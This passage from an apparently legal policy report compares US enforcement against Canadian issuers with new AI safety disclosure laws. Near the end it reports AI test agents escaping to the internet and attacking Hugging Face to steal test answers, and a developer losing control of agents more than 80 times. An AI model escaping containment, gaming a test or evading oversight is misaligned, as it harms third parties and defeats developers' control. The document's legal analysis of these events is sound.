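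The company might argue instead that "on track" was a forecast. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court in California accepted a similar argument about Tesla's statements that it was on track to reach a production goal. The statutory safe harbor would then protect the mining company if it had given meaningful warnings. But a general statement that permits "may be delayed" would probably not be enough, since the regulator had already told the company about a specific problem. Without a meaningful warning, buyers could win by proving that the company knew the forecast was misleading.

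If the letter never got beyond a local office, a Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail, because the people who approved the prospectus might have neither known about the warning nor recklessly ignored it. Section 11 would still make the company liable if "on track" was a statement of fact. If it was an opinion, the result would be less certain, and the court would have to consider what the company knew and how carefully it had checked.

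Case (c) depends on a difference between two SEC forms. Form 40-F requires companies that operate mines covered by the federal mine safety law to report serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths, but only in annual reports. Form F-10 has no such requirement. The citations were therefore not "required to be stated" in the prospectus unless Canada's general duty to disclose material facts covered them. It might cover them if the violations were likely to close a quarry that earned much of the company's profit.

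The result would also change if the prospectus praised the quarry's "excellent safety record", because leaving out the citations would make that statement a half-truth. Greene and colleagues advise companies to consider updating annual report items when they sell new securities. This advice is most useful when the prospectus repeats or incorporates old figures. If last year's report listed two citations and inspectors have since issued thirty, the old number could mislead buyers.

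If the company left the citations out of its annual report, it would break the SEC's rules, and the agency could act against it. Investors would still have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission made something else in the report misleading.

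## Whether retained liability is enforced against foreign companies

The fraud law that the United States kept under the MJDS does little if nobody can enforce it against a company whose managers, records and bank accounts are mostly in Canada. Investors and the SEC have sued Canadian companies and collected money from several of them. It is unclear whether they sue often enough, and recover enough, to make other companies careful.

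### Barrick and the Pascua-Lama mine

In May 2009 Barrick Gold, a Canadian company and one of the world's largest gold miners, announced that it would build a mine called Pascua-Lama in the Andes, on the border between Chile and Argentina. It expected to spend $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion and to produce gold from early 2013. By November 2012 the estimated cost had reached $8.0 billion to $8.5 billion. The next spring a court in Chile stopped work on the Chilean side, and the country's environmental regulator fined the company about $16 million. Barrick suspended construction indefinitely in October 2013.

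Investors sued in New York under Rule 10b-5. The documents they challenged included an MJDS filing, a Form 40-F from March 2013 that repeated the latest cost estimate. In April 2015, federal judge Scheindlin decided in *In re Barrick Gold Securities Litigation* which claims could go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true.

| Subject of the statements | Ruling | Reason |
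|---|---|---|
| Construction cost and schedule, including the figures in the Form 40-F | Dismissed | They were forecasts with specific warnings, and investors had not shown that managers knew they were false |
| Pascua-Lama as a "low-cost" mine | Dismissed | The phrase referred to the cost of producing each ounce of gold, not the cost of building the mine |
| Compliance with environmental permits | Allowed | Progress reports and the project's manager had told executives about violations |
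| Effective internal controls | Allowed | Internal reports from July 2011 described inaccurate reporting and weak cost management |
| Accounting for the mine's value | Allowed from July 2011 | Executives knew, or recklessly ignored, that Barrick might not recover its spending |

The forecasts show how much the state-of-mind requirement matters. An internal report of October 2010 had called the original budget infeasible and the schedule at least 18 months too short. Scheindlin accepted that such documents could show recklessness, but recklessness does not overcome the statutory safe harbor for forecasts. The investors also cited a 2006 or 2007 bid from the engineering company Bechtel that put the cost above $5 billion. Scheindlin answered that looking for a cheaper contractor does not prove that managers disbelieved the lower price.

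Scheindlin applied the same tests that an American company would face, and neither Canadian disclosure rules nor the Canadian format of Barrick's annual report affected her ruling. The claims that survived relied heavily on material outside that format. Barrick's chief executive told analysts on an October 2010 call that "we're in compliance with our permits", and the company repeated similar assurances in news it supplied on Form 6-K. The claims about internal controls used the executives' certificates that the United States had added to Form 40-F. This supports the critics who want a host country to require a few items of its own.

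Barrick also argued that it had warned investors about the Chilean lawsuit that eventually stopped construction. Scheindlin rejected this defense for the time being. An investor who believed Barrick's assurances about its permits would have thought the lawsuit unlikely to succeed, so the warning did not convey the real risk.

The parties settled for $140 million, and the court gave its final approval in December 2016, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Barrick Gold Securities Litigation* (2016). Only people who had bought on the New York Stock Exchange could share the money, since Scheindlin had dismissed the claims over Toronto purchases under *Morrison*. In Motley Rice's *Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval* (2016), the investors' lawyers put the highest possible damages at $3.987 billion:

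$140 million ÷ $3.987 billion = 3.5%

That total assumed that investors would win every disputed point. If the claims covered only the period from July 2011, and if damages excluded price falls caused by news unrelated to the surviving claims, the maximum was $1.04 billion and the settlement recovered about 13 percent of it. The median settlement in the federal courts of the same region between 2006 and 2015 recovered 2.3 percent. Motley Rice was asking the judge to approve the deal, so it had good reason to present it favorably, but nothing in these figures suggests that investors accepted less because Barrick was Canadian.

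Investors have pursued Barrick in Canada too. TJL's *Barrick Gold Corporation Pascua-Lama Securities Class Action* explains that a Quebec court has authorized a class action for residents of that province. Rochon Genova's *Barrick Gold* lists several statements over which an Ontario judge gave investors permission to sue. One gave the mine's construction budget as $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion and its expected production date as mid-2013. Scheindlin had dismissed claims over the same forecast. Ontario's statute requires no proof of scienter for core documents, so it may impose liability for forecasts that American law protects.

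### Other Canadian companies in American courts

By contrast, a federal judge let part of the case against Kinross Gold, another large Canadian miner, proceed. In 2010 Kinross paid $7.1 billion for a company that owned the Tasiast gold mine in Mauritania. Investors later complained that Kinross had misled them about how carefully it had examined the mine before the purchase and how quickly it could expand it. Menas Associates' *Mauritania* (2013) reports that the judge called the matter a "close question" in March 2013. The judge let investors sue only over losses between August 10, 2011, when Kinross delayed a study of the expansion, and January 17, 2012, the day after it announced a write-down of $2.94 billion. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the investors had adequately alleged that managers kept to the published schedule after learning that it was no longer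 viable. Their claims about the examination of the mine failed for lack of evidence of scienter.

Kinross denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $33 million, according to Miningmx's *Kinross pays $33m to disgruntled shareholder*. The settlement covered only shares bought in the United States, according to the notice Bernstein Liebhard issued for the investors. An Ontario judge had refused to let investors sue under the provincial statute, as Bennett Jones' *Plaintiffs Denied Leave in the Latest Decision under Part XXIII.1* (2013) describes. Kinross still agreed in April 2015 to settle the Ontario case for C$12.5 million, according to a notice on CNW (2015). Ontario's courts thus allowed claims against Barrick that New York's had rejected, but refused a case against Kinross after New York's had allowed one. An investor with access to only one country's law could therefore lose a claim that the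 other country's courts would hear.

The SEC has also brought cases itself. In June 2017, it charged Penn West Petroleum, an Alberta oil and gas company, and three former finance executives with accounting fraud. According to Hart Energy, the SEC alleged that Penn West had moved hundreds of millions of dollars of operating expenses into the accounts for long-term investment, which at times made its operating costs look as much as 20 percent lower. Operating costs indicate how efficiently an oil company extracts oil, so the change made Penn West look more efficient than it was. The company agreed to pay $8.5 million, according to the SEC's *Court Orders Oil and Gas Company to Pay Penalties for Accounting Fraud* (2017). Two of the executives settled in April 2020, and The Deep Dive's *Penn West's Former Execs Fined for 2013 Accounting Fraud* reports that they were fined $100,000 and $55,000.

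The Penn West case is stronger evidence that the SEC can punish a Canadian company than that it can detect misconduct by one, because the company said it had discovered the accounting practices itself, reported them to the SEC in July 2014 and corrected its accounts. The SEC then took almost three years to bring charges.

In a separate case, Kinross paid the SEC a $950,000 penalty over weak accounting controls at two African subsidiaries. Mining Journal reports that Kinross took almost three years to put adequate controls in place, although its internal audits repeatedly found widespread deficiencies. The SEC's order did not find that Kinross had paid bribes. A rule about controls lets the SEC act on poor record-keeping without proving that any published statement was false.

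Some Canadian companies have won such cases. A judge dismissed a second set of investor suits against Barrick in September 2018, in *Broadfoot v. Barrick Gold Corporation et al* (Buchwald, 2018). Investors in Kirkland Lake Gold alleged that its chief executive had emphasized growth from existing mines while the company was negotiating to buy a rival. The court first let the case proceed but ruled for the company in December 2024, according to Paul, Weiss (2024), the law firm that defended it. The chief executive's disputed statements included spoken answers to analysts, so the case had little to do with the format of an MJDS document.

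Barrick is the clearest test of an MJDS filing. Kinross and Penn West also sold shares to Americans through a New York listing, but the published summaries of their cases do not link the disputed statements to a particular MJDS form. The Barrick and Kinross investors relied on Rule 10b-5 rather than the stricter section 11. All three companies settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

### How often the SEC acts

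Researchers have tried to measure enforcement across all foreign companies because a handful of lawsuits cannot show how many false statements go unpunished. Most of this work tests the bonding hypothesis, the idea that a company from a country with weak investor protection can reassure investors by listing in New York and submitting to US securities law. This reassurance depends on someone enforcing that law.

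In *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, Siegel (2005) found that neither the SEC nor minority shareholders had effectively enforced US law against foreign companies listed in the United States. He searched the SEC's announcements of lawsuits from January 1995 to June 2002 and interviewed 116 investors' lawyers to find cases the search had missed. The most detailed evidence came from Mexico, where some company insiders took advantage of the weak enforcement and went unpunished.

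Siegel's finding that American enforcement was weak may also apply to Canadian companies. But the harm that followed in Mexico may not follow in Canada, because a Canadian insider who escapes the SEC may still face an active regulator and investors' lawsuits at home.

Shnitser (2010), in *A Free Pass for Foreign Firms?*, pointed out that Siegel had started from known cases rather than a full list of foreign companies, and so could not calculate what share of those companies the SEC had pursued. Shnitser compiled such a list, with 2,476 foreign companies that registered with the SEC between 2000 and 2008, and searched for actions against each one. Shnitser also reviewed all 1,455 SEC actions over companies' reports and disclosures in the same years.

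The table adds up Shnitser's annual counts of companies that the SEC pursued over their disclosures. It leaves out cases brought only against auditors and other outsiders, and it counts a company again if the SEC acted against it in another year.

| Fiscal years | Foreign companies pursued | Per 1,000 foreign companies a year | US companies pursued | Per 1,000 US companies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
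| 2000–2002 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 7.0 |
| 2003–2005 | 10 | 2.7 | 264 | 10.2 |
| 2006–2008 | 12 | 3.7 | 241 | 10.5 |

Over the nine years, the SEC pursued American companies about four and a half times as often as foreign ones. The gap had narrowed by 2008, when the SEC acted against 0.68 percent of foreign companies and 1.14 percent of American ones.

Canadian companies seem to have faced even less enforcement than other foreign companies. They made up about 40 percent of foreign companies on the SEC's lists but only 26 percent of the actions of all kinds (22 out of 86). There were about five actions a year for every 1,000 Canadian companies, compared with ten for every 1,000 other foreign companies. One scandal can distort such small numbers. For example, the SEC brought at least ten separate actions over the Dutch supermarket group Royal Ahold. Shnitser also did not separate Canadian companies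 that used the MJDS from those that did not.

Many of the 86 actions would not have worried a dishonest company. Twenty-five were against companies that had failed to file their reports, often for years. The SEC can easily revoke the registration of a company that has already abandoned the US market, but doing so deters few frauds.

The low rate has at least three possible explanations. Foreign companies may have made fewer false statements, perhaps because their home regulators supervised them well. The SEC may have missed more of their false statements, which is plausible for Canadian companies because SEC staff did not routinely read MJDS filings until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Or the SEC may have known of problems and chosen to pursue other cases. Shnitser cites legal scholar Donald Langevoort's argument that the agency gains less for its effort from a foreign case, because it must share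 control and credit with foreign officials and fewer victims live in the United States.

Case counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many false statements went undetected. For companies that use the MJDS, the counts are also too small. If the SEC pursued the 146 companies that filed on Form 40-F for 2023 at the average rate for American companies in Shnitser's data, it would bring about 1.3 disclosure cases a year. At the rate for foreign companies, it would bring about one every three years. Either rate would leave some years without any cases, so a year without cases is almost no evidence about whether the filings are honest.

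Bribery cases show that the SEC can reach foreign companies when it makes them a priority. It brought more than 30 actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in about three years from the start of 2006, more than in the previous 28 years combined, including actions against Siemens of Germany and Fiat of Italy. The SEC had advantages in those cases that it lacks in an ordinary disclosure case, because the Department of Justice took a leading part and a single source, such as the inquiry into the United Nations oil-for-food program in Iraq, could produce evidence against several companies at once.

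Private lawsuits could make up for a cautious regulator. No government agency in the United States or Canada had investigated Barrick's disclosures when investors won their $140 million. But Shnitser argued that courts were already restricting class actions against foreign companies before the *Morrison* ruling restricted them further. Guseva, who reviewed class actions from 2005 to 2015, noted that there was still no consensus on the ruling's overall effect.

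### What share prices suggest

If investors believe that US liability keeps foreign companies honest, they should pay more for shares that carry it. According to research that Shnitser cites, foreign companies listed on the main US exchanges were worth an average of 17.5 percent more than similar companies that were not between 1990 and 2001, and 14.3 percent more between 2002 and 2005. But a US listing also brings more publicity, buyers and disclosure, so the difference does not measure the value of the fraud law alone.

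*What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2015) tests more directly whether the threat of US lawsuits makes foreign companies more valuable. It studies how the market reacted on March 29, 2010, when the Supreme Court signaled in *Morrison* that it would limit the geographic reach of the fraud rules. The news was a surprise and affected foreign companies more than American ones. If the threat of lawsuits added value, foreign companies' shares should have fallen, but they rose or did not change significantly.

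Investors may have thought the lawsuits did little to prevent fraud, or they may have valued the protection but resented paying for the company's settlements and lawyers. Siegel explains the appeal of a US listing differently, suggesting that companies use it to build a reputation for honesty that they then have reason to protect.

The result gives some support to scholars who would rely on home-country liability, but it doesn't show what would happen if the United States gave up its fraud law, because *Morrison* left intact claims over shares bought in New York. The study also averages over companies from many countries, and shareholders in a company from a weakly regulated country may value US law more than shareholders in a Canadian company do.

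### Getting evidence out of Canada

The SEC can ask Canadian regulators for documents, bank and brokerage records, and witness statements. It can do this under a 1988 agreement with the securities commissions of Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia and, since 2002, under a similar agreement among securities regulators worldwide. An SEC lawyer who needs the emails of a former finance director in Calgary can therefore work through officials who have legal power over that person.

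Private investors have no such agreement. They can demand documents from the company they are suing, which must produce its records even if they are abroad. Barrick handed over about 2.2 million pages, of which more than 1.4 million were in Spanish and needed translation. To get evidence from anyone else in Canada, investors usually need a letter rogatory, a formal request from an American court for a Canadian court to order the person to cooperate.

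In the Barrick case, Motley Rice hired local lawyers and applied for letters covering six people in Canada and three in Chile. It also sought letters for the Canadian offices of the accounting firms Ernst & Young and PwC, after a dispute over whether the firms had to hand over records from Toronto without such letters. Even with the letters, an American court cannot normally force a foreign witness to appear at a trial in New York. Motley Rice told the court that it would be almost impossible to get trial testimony from many of the important witnesses. It was defending a settlement at the time and may have stressed these difficulties, but they did reduce the value of the claims.

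Former employees can provide some of the evidence that investors need before they have access to a company's internal records. Investors suing Barrick had no right to those records before the judge ruled on the complaint. Their lawyers identified more than 100 former employees and other people with relevant knowledge, contacted 86 and interviewed 22. The complaint included four of these accounts, along with internal progress reports the lawyers had obtained. A smaller loss might not have justified this work, so private suits are likely to concentrate on large companies whose shares have fallen a long way.

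### Collecting the money

If a company refuses to pay an American judgment and has no assets in the United States, the plaintiffs have to ask a Canadian court to enforce it. Canadian courts do so fairly readily. In *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada enforced a Florida judgment against Ontario residents who had sold a Florida building lot for US$8,000. They had not defended the case properly in Florida, and with interest they owed about C$800,000 by the time the case reached an Ontario court. The Court held that Canadian courts should enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had a real and substantial connection to the dispute. A defendant can still resist by proving that the plaintiff obtained the judgment by fraud, that the foreign procedure was unfair or that enforcement would offend Canadian public policy.

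A Canadian company that sold shares in New York under a US registration statement would find it hard to deny its connection to the United States. It would also be unlikely to persuade a Canadian court that liability for misleading investors offends public policy, since Ontario imposes similar liability. Investors with a final US judgment for damages can therefore expect to enforce it in Canada, though this requires a second case and takes longer.

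American fines are harder to collect in Canada, because Canadian courts have traditionally refused to enforce another country's penalties. The SEC avoided this problem with Penn West, which appeared in the American court and consented to its jurisdiction, according to the final judgment in a database at NYU Law.

Foreign companies usually have practical reasons to pay American judgments. A judgment creditor can seize a company's American property, such as a mine in Nevada. A company that wants to sell more securities to Americans also needs to settle its debts there, because otherwise underwriters would hesitate to handle the sale and creditors could try to seize the proceeds. Barrick needed capital urgently. On November 1, 2013, the day after it suspended work at Pascua-Lama and about five months after investors first sued, it announced a $3 billion share offering, partly to pay down debt.

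The companies that use the MJDS are therefore easier to reach than foreign companies in general. They have come to the United States to raise capital, most have shares worth a substantial amount, and many intend to raise more there. The hardest to reach is a company that sells securities to Americans once, fails, and leaves its remaining assets in Canada. Legal fees may use up much of its directors' insurance, and Canadian insolvency law ranks shareholders' fraud claims behind those of ordinary creditors, so buyers who win under section 11 could still recover almost nothing.

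## What AI laws already say about false safety statements and substitute reports

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that penalize false or misleading information about the risks of advanced AI models. The three states would also let a developer meet some of its state duties by following a federal standard, if one qualifies. None of the four accepts a foreign safety report the way the United States accepts a Canadian prospectus.

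The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because the state law makes developers publish information and leaves the public to judge it. The California and New York laws work much the same way.

### The state bans on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but only large ones must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

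SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company that lies about how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice has probably not broken this part of SB 53, though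 it may have broken consumer protection law.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, repeat the two bans and the exemption almost word for word. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
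|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Private suits under the act | Only by employees, over retaliation | None | None |
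| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Possibly all of them |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of any such company's annual revenue. The acts do not explain how to count violations, so a developer that repeats one false claim in five documents may have broken the law once or five times.

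The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers, but they face no penalty under these provisions because the penalty clause in all three states covers only large developers.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a short statement of who owns them and whom officials can contact. A company that puts false information in that filing can owe $1,000 for each day it leaves the information uncorrected. State officials can impose this penalty after a hearing, whereas the Attorney General has to go to court to penalize a false safety claim.

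### How the bans would apply to a safety report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco pays an outside laboratory to test whether its new model will help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory gets past the model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer could mislead readers of its transparency report in several ways:

- (a) It states that the safeguards stopped every attempt.
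- (b) It states that the safeguards stopped "most attempts" and leaves out that the other 30 produced usable instructions.
- (c) It does not mention the test.

Case (a) is a false statement. Case (b) is a half-truth, which the word "misleading" should cover. The ban probably does not cover case (c), because it applies to statements and the developer has made none. But a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results, so a report without them isn't a "compliant document", and California can impose the same penalty for that. Much like section 11 of the Securities Act, SB 53 therefore penalizes the omission of required information. A developer too small to count as large could lawfully stay silent about the test.

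Suppose the developer made claim (a) because a manager misread the laboratory's table. The manager acted in good faith, but the exemption also requires the statement to have been reasonable. If nobody checked the table before publication, the developer would probably be liable. This standard most resembles the negligence standard in section 17(a). It is stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter, but less strict than section 11, which holds companies strictly liable.

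SB 53's exemption protects only statements. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face the same penalty, even if it made an honest and reasonable mistake about what the framework required. Securities law does not normally punish a company for departing from a published plan unless the plan was deceptive when the company announced it.

Developers don't need California's approval of a transparency report before they release a model, so the Attorney General will usually depend on employees, outside researchers or an accident to reveal a falsehood. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety employees who report a violation to the Attorney General. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for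 five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published one.

Illinois also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the requirements on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever it finds. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions. This is closer to the work of a company's accountants than anything in the other two laws, but because the audit is annual, a model may have been on sale for months before an auditor looks at its safety report.

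### Replacing a state report with a federal one

Each state law has a reciprocity clause. In California, the clause is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of the Business and Professions Code and works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
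2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. To the extent that the developer meets that standard, California treats it as having met the state's own rules on incident reports.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the California law.
5. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must revoke the designation.

The fourth step resembles how American and Canadian regulators treat a breach of each other's disclosure rules as a breach of their own. The fifth step addresses a problem that concerned the SEC after Canada relaxed its review of rights offerings, though the California law sets no deadline for noticing such a change or acting on it.

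The clause covers only section 22757.13, which deals with incident reports. The ban on false statements and the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report are in section 22757.12, so they still apply to a developer that files its incident reports federally instead. If the developer sends a federal agency an incident report with an invented account of a catastrophic risk, California could still seek a penalty for the falsehood, much as the US and Canada keep their own fraud liability when they accept each other's disclosure documents under the MJDS.

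However, California might never receive the false report, because a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require developers to send anything to the state. New York's clause, in section 1422(8) to (10) of its General Business Law, follows the same steps but requires a developer to send New York a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. State officials can then compare the report with what the company has told the public.

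A designated standard does not have to be binding federal law, because both states accept guidance documents. A developer that chooses to follow a voluntary federal guide could therefore break state law by later ignoring it. The penalty may not apply to every departure from the guide, because the penalty clauses list particular failures, including failure to report an incident as the act requires, and a developer could argue that a lesser departure is not on the list.

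No state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (September 2026) still describes designation as a future step, and the New York and Illinois clauses do not take effect until January. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that AI companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. That framework could serve as a designated standard only if it counts as federal guidance and contains incident-reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to the states' own.

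The clauses in all three states name only federal standards, so a developer that has reported an incident to the European Commission must still report it to California. All three states do let a developer publish the contents of its transparency report as part of a larger document. A long report written for European officials could meet the California requirement if it contains everything on California's list and the developer publishes it on its website. That would save the developer from writing two documents, but California hasn't accepted any European requirement in place of its own.

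### The broader clause in Illinois

Section 17 of the Illinois law sets stricter conditions for the federal standard than the other two states do, but gives developers a broader benefit. The standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, as well as equivalent incident reporting. A developer that follows it counts as complying "with this Act", whereas the other two states limit the benefit to their rules on incident reports.

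The Illinois act bans false statements, and section 17 does not exclude that ban. Suppose our San Francisco developer fully complies with a designated federal standard and then publishes claim (a) about its safeguards. If the standard has no rule about public statements, the developer could argue that it has complied with the whole Illinois act and owes no penalty.

The Attorney General could answer that a developer counts as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, and that meeting a standard that does not cover public statements does not show that those statements were honest. Under Section 30, the act does not limit rights or remedies under other laws, so a consumer fraud claim would survive either way. Morrison Foerster describes the federal-standard clause as covering the framework, audits and incident reports, and does not suggest that it excuses false statements.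 This narrower reading is more convincing, but the legislature could have avoided the question by expressly excluding the ban on false statements from the clause, as the SEC did with its antifraud rules when it let foreign swap dealers follow their home countries' law. The developer's reading would give it something like the safe harbor that Canadian companies requested from the SEC in 1989 and did not get.

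The clause might also let the Illinois Attorney General enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to enforce, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. A separate Illinois bill would have certain developers certify to the Attorney General that they have a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Making a materially false statement or omitting a material fact in that certificate would itself be a violation.

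### The European rule on misleading information

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and did at least one of the following:

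- broke a relevant provision of the act;
- failed to answer a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing the model;
- refused the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

For a company with €500 million in turnover, the two limits are the same. For one with €20 billion, the maximum is much higher:

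3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A case about misleading information would normally begin with a formal request from the Commission under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

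The European rule on misleading information therefore mainly protects officials. If the San Francisco developer posts claim (a) on its website, California can penalize it for that public statement. The Commission would have to show that the developer broke another duty, or request the test results and show that it repeated the claim in its reply. European consumer law may also apply if the claim misled customers.

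Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to send the Commission's AI Office a model report for each of their riskiest models. Article 101 lists "misleading information" alongside the failure to answer a request under Article 91, so a company could argue that this item doesn't cover a false report it sent without such a request. That argument would not protect the company for long, because the Commission can formally request the same report, and a developer that hides a serious risk has probably also failed in its duty to assess and reduce that risk.

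The Commission can punish a developer for giving incomplete information without finding that the omission made a statement misleading. If it asks for every test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons and the developer leaves one out, the answer is incomplete even if everything in it is true. The comparable American rule for investors, Rule 10b-5(b), does not cover pure omissions.

The AI Act also requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they sell a model. The representative keeps the technical documentation available to officials for ten years, so the role is somewhat broader than that of the agent a Canadian company appoints on Form F-X. The act has no clause letting a developer submit an American safety report in place of the required documentation.

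### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

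OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model with high cybersecurity risk could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, and OpenAI acknowledged that it relied on substitute measures.

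The dispute shows a weakness in laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. Canadian regulators write and interpret the rules for a Canadian prospectus, but a developer writes its own safety framework, so it can choose vague wording and later defend the reading that suits it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a company can describe a change as a clarification, and a court would then have to decide what the original words meant.

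The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The accusation remains unproven, and the private group that made it cannot seek penalties under SB 53.

The largest case so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53. Most of the act's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic losses. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic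 risk.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because the company did not follow its own policies. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

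The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and has no catastrophe threshold, so the state can challenge a misleading statement about a test environment without proving that the statement concerned a risk of 50 deaths. A breach of another statute can also count as an "unlawful" practice, so the state may be able to use the law against smaller developers that break the SB 53 ban.

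The older law can also be more expensive for a company. Its basic penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count violations by the number of people or communications involved:

$1 million ÷ $2,500 = 400 violations

If a court counts more than 400 violations of the older law, the total penalty can therefore exceed the penalty for a single violation of SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical mesh. Most of the penalties were set at $1,250 for each misleading communication under the older law and the state's false advertising law.

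Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they cannot collect penalties. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice, so the groups plausibly have standing to sue.

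Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Fortune (2026) reported the state's claim that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. According to PPC Land (2026), the ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida brought the case under general consumer and injury law, so a state can pursue false safety claims without an AI safety statute. SB 53 and its counterparts add a list of facts that developers must publish, which gives investigators specific statements to check.

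### Developers whose shares trade publicly

Anthropic listed its shares in the United States in November 2026, so it now has the liabilities of a listed American company for what it tells investors about safety. Fraud law already covered its private share sales. The parent companies of Google's and Meta's AI laboratories have been listed for years, but Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI, so a false statement about the safety of its models is more likely to affect its share price.

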